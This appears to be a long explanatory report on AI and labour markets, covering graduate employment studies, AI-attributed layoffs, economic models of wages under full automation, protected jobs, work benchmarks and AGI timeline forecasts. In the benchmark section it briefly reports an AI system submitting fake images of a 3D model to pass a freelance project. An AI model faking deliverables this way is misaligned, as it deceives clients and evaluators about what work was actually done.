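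This is consistent with the payroll study, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues count jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu count people without work. Suppose that out of 1,000 recent graduates, 570 have jobs in exposed occupations, 370 have other jobs and 60 are looking for work. A few years later, 500 have jobs in exposed occupations, 440 have other jobs and 60 are looking for work. Employment in the exposed occupations has fallen by 12%, but the unemployment rate is still 6%.

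Whether these graduates are worse off depends on which other jobs they take. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst may be happy as a teacher, but probably less so as a waiter. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the labour research institute EPI, reports that the share of recent graduates in jobs that do not require a degree has risen only slightly over the past three years. That is some evidence against a large shift into worse jobs, at least so far. EPI also found that unemployment had risen among young people both with and without degrees. If AI were the main cause, unemployment should have risen more among graduates, since they hold more of the jobs exposed to AI.

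Fairlie and Wu's method could still miss an effect of AI. They tested whether 2026 differed from the four previous summers, so if AI had been gradually reducing hiring since 2024, the comparison years would already include part of the effect. People who respond to a bad job market by going back to university also drop out of their sample. A modest increase in unemployment could be hard to detect, because a general household survey reaches relatively few recent graduates. Their results do make a sudden, large rise in graduate unemployment in 2026 unlikely.

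They also checked whether unemployment in 2026 was related to the AI exposure of graduates' occupations or to how easily people could do the work remotely. They found some evidence of a link with remote work, which gives Deming's explanation some support.

### Evidence from France and Denmark

Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that employers in France have hired fewer young people on permanent contracts since the end of 2022. The decline is larger in occupations where AI can do or assist with more of the tasks. Fewer contracts are also ending. Firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from other firms in their total number of employees.

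Employment can stay the same when hiring falls if fewer people leave their jobs. A firm with 100 employees that used to lose and replace 20 a year might now lose and replace only 15. It still employs 100 people but has five fewer openings a year. Existing employees may not notice, while someone looking for a first job has a harder time. France and the United States have very different employment laws, so a similar pattern in both suggests that American rules or institutions are not the whole cause. Remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic remain possible causes because both countries experienced them.

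In the Danish study *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on either. The surveys asked workers whether they used AI, which is more reliable than inferring it from job titles. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now. The study also could not measure any effect on people whom employers never hired, because its records covered existing workers.

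Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not can also be misleading. A growing firm may have more money to spend on AI, so AI would appear to create jobs that the firm would have added anyway. A struggling firm might adopt AI to cut costs, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. The French finding about total employment is reassuring, but it does not isolate AI's effect.

### Pay

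AI has affected pay less visibly than hiring. In the ADP records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries changed by similar amounts in occupations more and less exposed to AI, for both young and older workers.

Average salaries can be misleading when hiring falls, because the workers who remain have more experience and higher pay, so the researchers looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, base pay after inflation grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting salaries for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure. These pay differences were small compared with the gap in employment.

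The records leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares. These are often large in well-paid exposed occupations, so employers could have cut them without any change in the data. Employers are also often reluctant to lower salaries and may hire fewer people instead. Stable pay is therefore weak evidence that demand for these workers has not fallen.

Nationally, average hourly wages rose 3.0% over the year to November 2026 while prices rose about 3.7%, so an hour's wage bought slightly less than a year before. Compensation per hour, which includes benefits, was still growing faster than prices in the third quarter. Rainey quotes Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, as saying wage growth was the lowest in more than five years. Wages normally rise faster when unemployment is this low. Competition from AI could be one reason they have not, but no study has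 established this, and the national average includes many occupations that AI has barely affected.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Employers increasingly give AI as a reason for cutting jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the layoffs that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total for November 2026 at 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 28% of these cuts to AI. The employers citing AI included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026).

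According to a Chinese news report on the same data, CFi.CN's *AI layoffs surge sixteenfold in November* (2026), employers attributed 20,992 job cuts to AI in November and 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year. The eleven-month total is 160% higher than in the same period of 2025 and makes up 21% of all announced cuts. It is still small compared with the workforce, at about one cut for every 1,150 employed Americans. Even if AI had caused all of these layoffs and none of the workers had found another job, the layoffs would have raised the unemployment rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

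Total announced layoffs fell by 41% over the same period, but this is weak evidence that AI is doing little harm. More than half of the fall came from government, which had announced roughly 300,000 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 and only 23,794 in 2026. Technology companies announced 16% more cuts than the year before.

Announcements also differ from actual layoffs because they may describe plans for years ahead. In November, Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company based in Ohio, said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Ohio employers announced 15,790 cuts that month, compared with 1,380 a year earlier, so this one plan may account for much of November's jump. Some of the reduction could come from retirements, and the company could still change its plans.

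The reasons employers give for layoffs are even harder to verify. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is using AI than that it hired too many people or that sales are weak. A company might also cite AI when it cuts staff to pay for data centres, even though no AI system has taken over their work. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, argues that AI was a scapegoat for layoffs because until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. He invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but it is worth checking for any particular layoff whether AI could do the work at the time.

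A layoff announcement that cites AI is more credible if the employer specifies which tasks AI now does. Challenger and the labour market data firm Lightcast recommend that employers do so, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Better evidence would be that the system was in use before the layoffs and that the company did not later hire other people or a contractor to do the same work.

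The count can also be too low. Some employers may leave out AI to avoid bad publicity. More importantly, SIEPR reports that human resources executives say AI's effects are more evident in jobs that companies merge or decide not to fill. A firm that used to recruit 50 trainees a year and now recruits 20 has not laid anyone off, so the 30 missing jobs do not appear in Challenger's figures.

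## What happens to wages if machines can do every task

If machines could do every task, workers would probably receive a much smaller share of what the economy produces. Most economic models of this case support that conclusion, but their results for wages differ. Depending on the model, total wages are at least as high as in a world without AI, wages fall far below today's level, or they become too low to live on. The differences come mainly from assumptions about scarce resources, such as land and energy, and from the economy each model starts with. These results are theoretical, and most concern the extreme case in which human labour loses much of its value. They don't show how likely that case is.

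### Why pay would depend on the cost of compute

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, has built one of the simplest models of an economy with AGI. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AGI exists and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Each task can then be done either by a person or with a certain amount of compute. For physical tasks, "compute" also includes the energy machines need.

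Restrepo argues that machines could do even work that seems to require a human, such as therapy, because enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. In his view, replacing a therapist might be very expensive but not impossible. In *Discussion*, a published response to his work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this holds for sport, because people watch athletes partly for the human struggle. They add that such exceptions would not stop growth, since output could keep rising even if machines did only some of the tasks.

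Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. Arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary.

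He shows that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. If only human engineers could run power stations while the compute for everything else doubled every year, electricity would soon run short. Extra compute would then add very little, and the engineers' pay would rise sharply. Eventually it would be worth using some of the compute to do the engineers' work. Supplementary work never becomes valuable enough to force this change, so people may keep some of it.

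Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, the output of the economy is

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Y is output and Q is the amount of compute. H is all human work, measured by the compute needed to replace it. If replacing each of ten workers takes three units of compute, H is 30. A is the output per unit of compute. The full equation has another term for supplementary work that only people do, but this work is always worth less than the compute needed to replace it.

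An extra worker adds as much to output as the compute that could do the same work, so employers competing for workers pay a wage equal to the value of that output. Suppose A, the output per unit of compute, is 1 and there are 100 workers, each equivalent to one unit of compute. With 100 units of compute, output is 200. Workers earn 100 of that, or 1 each, so the labour share is 50%. With 9,900 units of compute, output is 10,000, but workers still earn 1 each, so their share is 1%.

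Wages stay above zero because compute is still scarce. When a person does a task, the compute that would have done it can produce something else. But wages do not grow with the economy, even in supplementary work that machines never take over. If people in those jobs earned more than the cost of replacing them, employers would replace them.

Restrepo compares the computing capacity of brains and machines to illustrate how small the labour share could become. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. On these figures, eight billion brains still have far more capacity than all the computers. In the long run, however, computers might reach 10⁵⁴ calculations per second, and human work would be a negligible part of the total.

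The essay *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* questions whether capital could grow that much. People add capital only while the return covers wear, obsolescence and the reward savers want for waiting. A shortage of land could lower the return, and rapid progress would make last year's AI obsolete sooner. If compute in the example stopped growing at 400 units, workers would keep 20% of output. Labour's share would therefore vanish only if investment in machines stayed profitable however many there already were.

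### Whether workers would earn less than before

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no compute, where people do everything. In his proof, 1% of workers, with a typical mix of skills, move to a zone without AI and work as people did before. If the whole workforce used to produce 100, the zone produces 1. The rest of the economy loses what these workers contributed, which equals their wages. If those wages were only 0.8, the move would raise total output by 0.2. But in Restrepo's model, work is already divided under competition so that no such move can increase output. The workers must therefore have earned at least 1, and by the same reasoning the whole workforce must earn at least 100.

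This result concerns total wages, so people with some skills could still lose. The proof also assumes that the zone needs only people. If it needs land, energy or metal, it has to compete with the AI economy for them, and its workers may produce less than before. Thompson and colleagues point out that the result holds only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. Restrepo accepts this limit, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would help workers who own land, but might not help those who rent their homes.

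Another limitation is the starting point. Today's economy already uses machines for many tasks, and workers earn much more than they would without them. Thompson and colleagues think it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that wages could fall a lot. In their model, one unit of capital (which includes compute and robots) does as much as one unit of labour in the tasks that machines can do. Labour is scarce and well paid while many tasks still require people and capital is plentiful. As machines take on more complex tasks, workers crowd into the few that still require people. Eventually a worker earns no more than the unit of capital that could do the same job.

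The simulations start with machines doing 61% of tasks, 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, and a labour share of 66%. The table applies the model's equations to these starting values. It changes only the share of tasks that machines can do and keeps capital and technology constant.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 61% (starting point) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
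| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 100% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

Going from a partly automated economy to full automation raises output by 31% and cuts the wage by 64%, to the same level as in an economy with no automation. This fall in the wage is compatible with Restrepo's proof because he compares full automation with no automation, while Korinek and Suh compare it with the partly automated economy. Korinek and Suh's comparison is more useful for people who work today.

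The wage reaches its lowest level when machines can do about 82% of tasks. More investment delays the fall but cannot prevent it if machines can eventually do every task. In a simulation where that takes 20 years, wages rise slightly before collapsing, while in one where it takes five, they collapse after about three years.

The blog post *wages under superintelligence* uses lorry driving to illustrate why more capital may not raise wages. A lorry driver earns a good wage partly because of the lorry. If an AI driver could get more out of each lorry, the AI company would outbid the human driver to rent it. Building more lorries would not change this as long as there were enough AI drivers for all of them. People could end up earning only what they can produce without equipment.

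In Korinek and Suh's model, an endless supply of harder tasks protects wages only if capital grows fast enough to keep labour scarce. With their numbers, wages grow in the long run if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and collapse above that rate. In a simulation where the rate is 1%, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep up. In a second simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough capital.

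The collapse also depends on technology staying the same apart from automation. If machines did research as well, a unit of capital or labour could produce more each year, and wages could rise again after falling. In Restrepo's model with automated science, wages also rise with the level of technology, but output grows faster because compute grows too. Workers could then become steadily richer while their share of income approached zero.

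### How wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by Epoch AI, argues that a wage equal to the cost of compute may be too low to live on. He treats AGI as an enormous addition to the labour supply. If something essential to production, such as land, stays fixed, each additional worker, human or AI, contributes less than the one before.

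His argument uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

L is labour (including AI systems that do the work of people), K is capital and W is land. A now stands for the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c measure how much each input matters, and they add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays the same, the wage halves. If they grow a millionfold, it falls by three quarters. Technology would have to become twice as productive in the first case, and four times as productive in the second, to keep the wage unchanged.

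Without land in the formula, the wage would stay constant as labour and capital grew together. Barnett's result therefore differs from Restrepo's because of this fixed resource. Even without a shortage of land, wages could fall for a while if AI systems multiplied faster than the railways, factories and other physical capital they work with.

Barnett thinks technology could improve fast enough to keep wages from falling for many years, even after companies deploy AGI widely, but not forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, the fixed resources would matter more and more.

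Machines that can do every task could push wages down, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution, when populations grew faster than farming improved and wages stayed close to subsistence. If wages fell further, people died and labour became scarcer, which set a lower limit on wages. AI systems do not need food, so the limit would be the cost of keeping them running. If running them cost less than feeding a person, human wages could fall below subsistence and stay there. Land might also become more valuable for running computers than for growing food, which would make food more expensive.

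Korinek and Suh reach a similar conclusion when they add a fixed resource that accounts for 10% of output. Wages peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital after about 25, even though some tasks always require people. With the same assumptions about savers and depreciation as before, the wage would eventually fall to 0.14, compared with 0.50 for full automation in the table above. This version also assumes no other improvements in technology.

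Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses informed by his argument, not calculated from the formula, so the direction of the effect deserves more weight than the numbers. He expects regulation and a preference for human workers to support wages for some time. Even if wages fell below subsistence, people could still live comfortably on investments, public payments or charity.

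### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage

Some economists reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do when they spend time on it. People can have a comparative advantage in some tasks even if AI is better at everything.

Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or clean ten offices in an hour, while a person can write one report or clean one office. Each office the AI cleans means ten fewer reports, while each office the person cleans means only one fewer. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cleaning, and total output is higher if the person cleans and the AI writes reports.

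How much the person earns depends on what the AI costs. If the AI costs $20 an hour to run, it can clean an office for $2 and write a report for 20 cents. The person can then earn $2 an hour by cleaning, ten times as much as by writing, so they gain from specialising and trading. But if food and rent cost $4 for every hour they work, they cannot live on that wage. If the AI cost $1,000 an hour, the same person with the same comparative advantage could earn $100 an hour.

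Cheap machines would also make many products cheaper, so $2 might buy more than it does now. This helps less with rent and food, which depend on land. Comparative advantage shows that both sides benefit from trade, but it does not set a lower limit on what either side receives.

Restrepo adds that AI could work in every field and still be consistent with comparative advantage. In textbook examples of trade between two countries, a very large country may make both products because the small one cannot supply enough. AI would be like the large country. It could both clean offices and write reports, and its costs would then set the price of both.

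### Gradual and abrupt changes in pay

Even if wages eventually reach the same level, people would experience a slow adjustment very differently from a sudden one. In Restrepo's model, the speed of the adjustment depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is scarce, it may be possible to automate a task long before it is worthwhile. If algorithms are the limit, there may be plenty of compute for a task but no program that can do it.

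If accountants earn $50 an hour and a system that can do all their tasks costs $80 an hour to run, employers keep the accountants. They switch to the system only when the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't suddenly cut pay. After that, accountants' pay follows the price of compute, which gradually falls towards its long-run level. Wages in an occupation may dip earlier, while machines take over some of its tasks and workers move to the others. But total wages across all workers rise throughout this transition if, as Restrepo assumes, automation in some areas makes labour more valuable elsewhere.

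Suppose compute is cheap, but no one has worked out how to automate the last part of an accountant's job. Accountants may earn a lot because every firm still needs them for that part. If a new system can do it too, and replacing an accountant costs $5 an hour, accountants' pay falls at once from $50 an hour to $5. They cannot avoid the cut by switching to other tasks they are able to do, because machines can now do all of those tasks. Meanwhile, pay may rise sharply but temporarily in occupations that AI cannot yet handle.

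The wage collapses in Korinek and Suh's main simulations are abrupt because machines take over tasks as soon as the technology allows. In an extension, they consider a burst of progress that makes it possible to automate many tasks before there is enough compute to do them. Wages then fall gradually as companies install more compute, which earns very high returns in the meantime. Once people have left the newly automated tasks, wages rise again if there are other tasks left for them to do.

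Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit some tasks and algorithms to limit others. They cite an analysis of computer vision, which found that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. However, better algorithms can reduce the compute a task needs, so a task that looks too expensive to automate can become cheap without new chips. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

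### How wages can rise while the labour share falls

Autor and Kausik found that the falling labour share has raised average wages in the United States, because the gain in output outweighed workers' smaller share of it. They also prove that, for a given technology, the labour share that produces the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. The proof assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling all inputs doubles output.

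They estimate that a 1% fall in the US labour share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, raises the average wage by about 2.4%. In the other eleven countries they studied, the average labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021. They think this reduced wage growth by an amount equal to about 6% of the growth that took place.

The same theory shows that a falling labour share raises wages only up to a point, since a labour share of zero would mean a wage of zero. In a simple version of its formula, with 100 units of capital per hour of work, the wage rises from 3.8 when the labour share is 60% to 8.0 when it is 20%, then falls to 6.3 at 10% and about 1 at 1%.

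The estimate also depends on the units used to measure capital. The formula compares dollars of capital with hours of work. If it used thousands of dollars instead, it could imply that a falling labour share reduces wages. The 2.4% estimate is therefore less certain than it looks, even for the past.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) also finds that AI raises wages unless it can replace labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates come from technologies that could do only part of what people do, so AGI may well replace labour that easily. Both studies are more informative about limited displacement than about an economy where machines can do every task.

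### Whether anyone could buy what machines produce

If wages collapsed, companies might struggle to find customers. The writer Martin Ford, quoted in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (Imas, 2026), argues that an economy based on mass production would have to decline, because the people who buy its products depend on wages. Full automation might then leave machines idle and even reduce output.

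Imas describes an island where 100 workers and ten owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten of each per day. When machines take over both fishing and harvesting, the workers lose their income and stop buying. The owners still want only 200 items a day, although the machines could produce 10,000, so they have no reason to run the machines at full capacity or build more.

He also works through an example with money. Before AGI, output is 100 and workers receive 60% of it. They spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. People also spend 38 regardless of their income. After AGI, workers receive only 5% of output, and lower prices raise fixed spending from 38 to just 40. Output falls to about 52, even though the economy could produce more than before.

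The size of this fall depends on what happens to the owners' savings. Every dollar that companies earn from sales becomes someone's income, through wages, profits, rent or payments to suppliers. If workers receive less of it, owners receive more. Owners can spend this money on themselves or invest it in new machines, power stations and research, and both create demand. Imas leaves investment out of the example to keep it simple, so the owners' savings disappear.

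When he includes investment, it has to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output at 100. He thinks this is unrealistic unless there are many more profitable opportunities. Korinek and Suh assume such opportunities in their model. After full automation, their numbers imply that households save 56% of output and put all of it into new capital, and the economy grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. The disagreement is therefore about whether new machines remain profitable when there are already very many of them and few people earn wages.

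Owners would probably also find new things to buy. Imas mentions life extension, virtual reality and AI companions, and notes that earlier generations could not have imagined air conditioning or video games. He concludes that weak demand could slow growth but is unlikely to make the economy shrink, partly because governments would intervene first.

But a shortage of buyers could happen with much less automation. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study an increase in the share of income going to capital from 40% to 43%. This raises what the economy could produce by 10%. Owners spend less of their income than workers do, however, so demand falls. If the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate constant, output falls by about 7% and unemployment rises. Companies that expect weak sales have no reason to invest more.

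If the central bank instead adjusts interest rates to keep everyone employed, output rises by 10%. Investment drives the growth at first, while workers' consumption falls before eventually rising above its original level. This policy has problems too. Automation initially reduces the demand for labour, so real wages have to fall to preserve jobs. Employers rarely cut pay, so this happens through higher prices. Later, weak spending by workers may require very low interest rates, and central banks cannot easily push rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf's example does not reach that limit, but it starts from a real return of 5.5%, which leaves a lot of room to cut.

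In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show that a company may automate even if it expects demand to fall, because other companies in its industry bear most of the lost sales. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI can do the same job for $30. The company saves $70, before the cost of integrating the system. The lost wages reduce spending on the industry's products by $35, but if there are ten similar companies, each loses only $3.50 in sales. Each company weighs its $70 saving against its own $3.50 loss, so in this model they automate nearly twice as much as would be best for their combined profits.

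In the model, companies automate too much, but they still sell everything they make, at lower prices. The basic version assumes that owners spend none of their income on the industry's products and that wages do not change. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains when they relax these assumptions, though wage changes can prevent it from starting in some cases.

Output could also fall because people save too little. In *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas summarises, young people save part of their wages for retirement, and this money funds the economy's capital. When software replaces the people who write it, wages fall and so do savings. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% but ends up 4.2% below its original level, with wages 25% lower. If people save a much larger share of their income, they are permanently better off. Owners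 could prevent the decline by reinvesting their profits, just as they could make up for workers' lost spending.

A wage collapse would therefore most plausibly change what the economy produces, with a risk of recession during the transition. A supermarket chain that sells to people on ordinary wages could lose most of its customers while a chipmaker gets more orders than it can fill.

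## What work people may keep, and how fast the change could come

In the models where wages collapse, machines can do all or nearly all tasks for less than a person costs. People might still keep some paid work because customers want a human, because the law requires one, because robots lag behind at physical work, or because AI keeps failing at a step the rest of a job depends on. Customers and laws could protect some jobs even from machines that match people at everything, but the other two protections last only until the machines improve. Forecasts of when AI will match office workers range from 2027 to around 2050, and employers could take years after that to replace people.

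### Customers who prefer a person

Some jobs may survive because customers want a human to do them, even if a machine would be cheaper and better. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) calls these "nostalgic jobs" and suggests priests, judges and lawmakers as possible examples. People already pay a lot to see musicians perform, although recorded music costs almost nothing. In Restrepo's model, even people in supplementary work cannot earn more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. Nostalgic jobs could escape that limit because compute cannot replace a worker whom customers want to be human.

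In a much richer economy, this preference would not have to be very strong to support many workers. Suppose workers now receive 60% of output. If output grew tenfold and people spent just 6% of it on human services, the workers who provided them would earn as much in total as all workers do today.

Korinek and Juelfs note that nostalgic jobs depend on three conditions. Customers must be able to tell a person from a machine, which is already hard in a written conversation. They must still prefer the person when the machine does the job better. They also need enough income to pay, and if most wages collapsed, that money would have to come from investments or public payments.

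People have often given up human service when a machine was cheaper or quicker. Many now use cash machines and booking websites where they once dealt with bank tellers and travel agents. The preference for humans seems stronger in the performing arts, but thousands of people can watch the same concert, so few performers are needed. Childcare and nursing could employ far more people because each worker can look after only a few others. But it is unclear whether parents would pay several times as much for a human carer if a machine had a better safety record.

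### Laws that require a person

The law can require a person to do a job, however little a machine would cost. Many countries allow only licensed professionals to prescribe certain medicines or represent clients in court. One reason is that people can be held accountable. A regulator can take away a negligent doctor's licence, and a court can send a corrupt judge to prison, but neither penalty would work on software. The company behind the software could pay damages, but patients might still want a particular person to answer for a decision.

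A law that requires a person to approve AI's work may protect few jobs. Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to write a contract. If AI writes it and the lawyer spends 30 minutes checking it, each lawyer can handle ten times as many contracts. Unless clients want ten times as many, law firms will need fewer lawyers. If the remaining lawyers stop checking contracts carefully, the law will still protect their jobs but will do little to protect clients from mistakes.

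Governments can also change the law, and the case for doing so gets stronger as AI improves. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Korinek and Juelfs argue that AI judges could eventually be more accurate and less biased than human ones. Voters may still want a human to decide whether someone goes to prison, but they probably care less about who drafts a lease, so legal protection may last longest in a few prominent roles.

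### Physical work

Companies can copy software in seconds, but they have to build, power and maintain every robot. Many physical jobs also take place in surroundings that change from day to day. Helping a frightened patient out of a bath in a cramped bathroom is much less predictable than welding identical car doors all day. Purely cognitive work makes up perhaps 10% to 20% of the economy, so AI that could do only this work would leave a great deal for people to do.

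Even after someone developed robots that could do most physical work, manufacturers would need time to build enough of them. Suppose they had built a million robots, each able to replace one worker, and needed 100 million. This would take almost seven years if the number doubled every year, or about 13 if it doubled every two years. AI could shorten the wait by helping to design better robots and factories, and the prospect of automating so much work would attract a lot of investment.

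Wages for physical work could fall long before robots can do it, because office workers who lose their jobs to AI would look for work as carers, drivers and builders. Training and strength requirements would limit this competition, but many physical jobs take only weeks to learn.

### One task that holds up the rest

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that "weak links" limit the gains from automation. When production depends on many steps, the steps that improve most slowly limit total output. Suppose an analyst writes a report in ten steps of an hour each, and AI can do nine of them instantly. The last step still takes an hour, so the analyst can write at most ten times as many reports. If AI instead takes six minutes for each of its nine steps, a report takes 114 minutes, and the analyst can write only about five times as many.

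The analyst's remaining step can become very valuable. If lower prices lead clients to order more than ten times as many reports, firms will need more analysts than before and may have to raise their pay. But if clients order only twice as many, firms will need only a fifth of their current analysts.

Korinek and Juelfs use an extreme example to explain why essential work may not pay well. They imagine an economy where one worker has to switch on the machines every morning. Nothing would get made without that worker, but a second one would add almost nothing. Because millions of people could press the switch, the wage could fall below the cost of living. Weak links therefore support wages only if the remaining tasks need many people or skills that few people have.

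Companies would have a strong incentive to automate the last human step, as they would with Restrepo's bottleneck work. If AI lacks only a skill, the next model might have it, but a step that requires a new kind of robot could take much longer to automate.

### How much paid work AI can complete

A single serious mistake can make a whole piece of work useless, so testing AI on complete projects is a good way to find its weaknesses. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It uses 240 real projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

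The best system completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came third with 6.3%. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the best score today is probably higher.

Part of the improvement came from how the researchers ran the models. They added another AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. US export controls interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the remaining 22.

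Acceptable work can be expensive even when each attempt is cheap, because the client also pays for failed attempts. The projects were worth about $600 each on average. If Fable 5 had used its full budget every time, a client would have paid about $930 for each acceptable result, and someone would also have had to find the failures. Actual spending may have been lower.

For now, finding the failures in AI's work can require a skilled person. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its model, and evaluators could detect the fakes only by opening the model itself. When AI was used to grade the projects, it overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold.

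Tests that give credit for partly completed work produce much higher scores. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work from their own organisation, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A report that meets 13 of 20 requirements would get that score, but a manager might still have to reject it. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the newest from the same two companies, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

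All these tests begin after someone has chosen the task and described what they want. So does GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare AI's work with a human expert's on tasks from 44 occupations. Employees also have to find out what a client really needs, notice problems that no one has asked about and persuade colleagues to change their plans. The Remote Labor Index covers only work that suits remote freelancers, so it can't show how well AI would do as a nurse or a sales manager.

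The tests can also underestimate how many jobs are at risk, because they measure what AI does alone. If a designer needs ten hours to make an animation but only three to correct an AI version, three designers can do the work of ten. An employer could then cut jobs even if AI never completed an animation by itself. The low scores are good evidence that AI could not replace most remote workers outright in 2026, but much weaker evidence that employers will keep needing as many of them.

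### When AI could match office workers

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in November that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They assume that no one deliberately slows development by much.

A larger panel gave much later dates for a different milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is based on an April and May survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events.

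| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all office work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | In every mainly non-physical occupation, AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050 |
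| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same milestone as the experts | Median of 2047 |

The 2050 and 2047 dates apply only if the milestone is reached this century, which the median forecaster in both groups considered 80% likely. If it is, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Combining these figures suggests roughly a 20% chance overall by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

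The difference in milestones explains little of the gap between the forecasts. AI that could automate all office work would presumably also meet the panel's standard, unless it was very expensive. However, the panel's question required more than half of its members to agree that such AI existed, which could add some delay.

In early November, after the panel had answered, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

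Faster progress matters so much to them because better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. They also tried simpler methods that leave out further acceleration, and most of these still gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for AI that can replace the best researchers. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on recent data from a single company.

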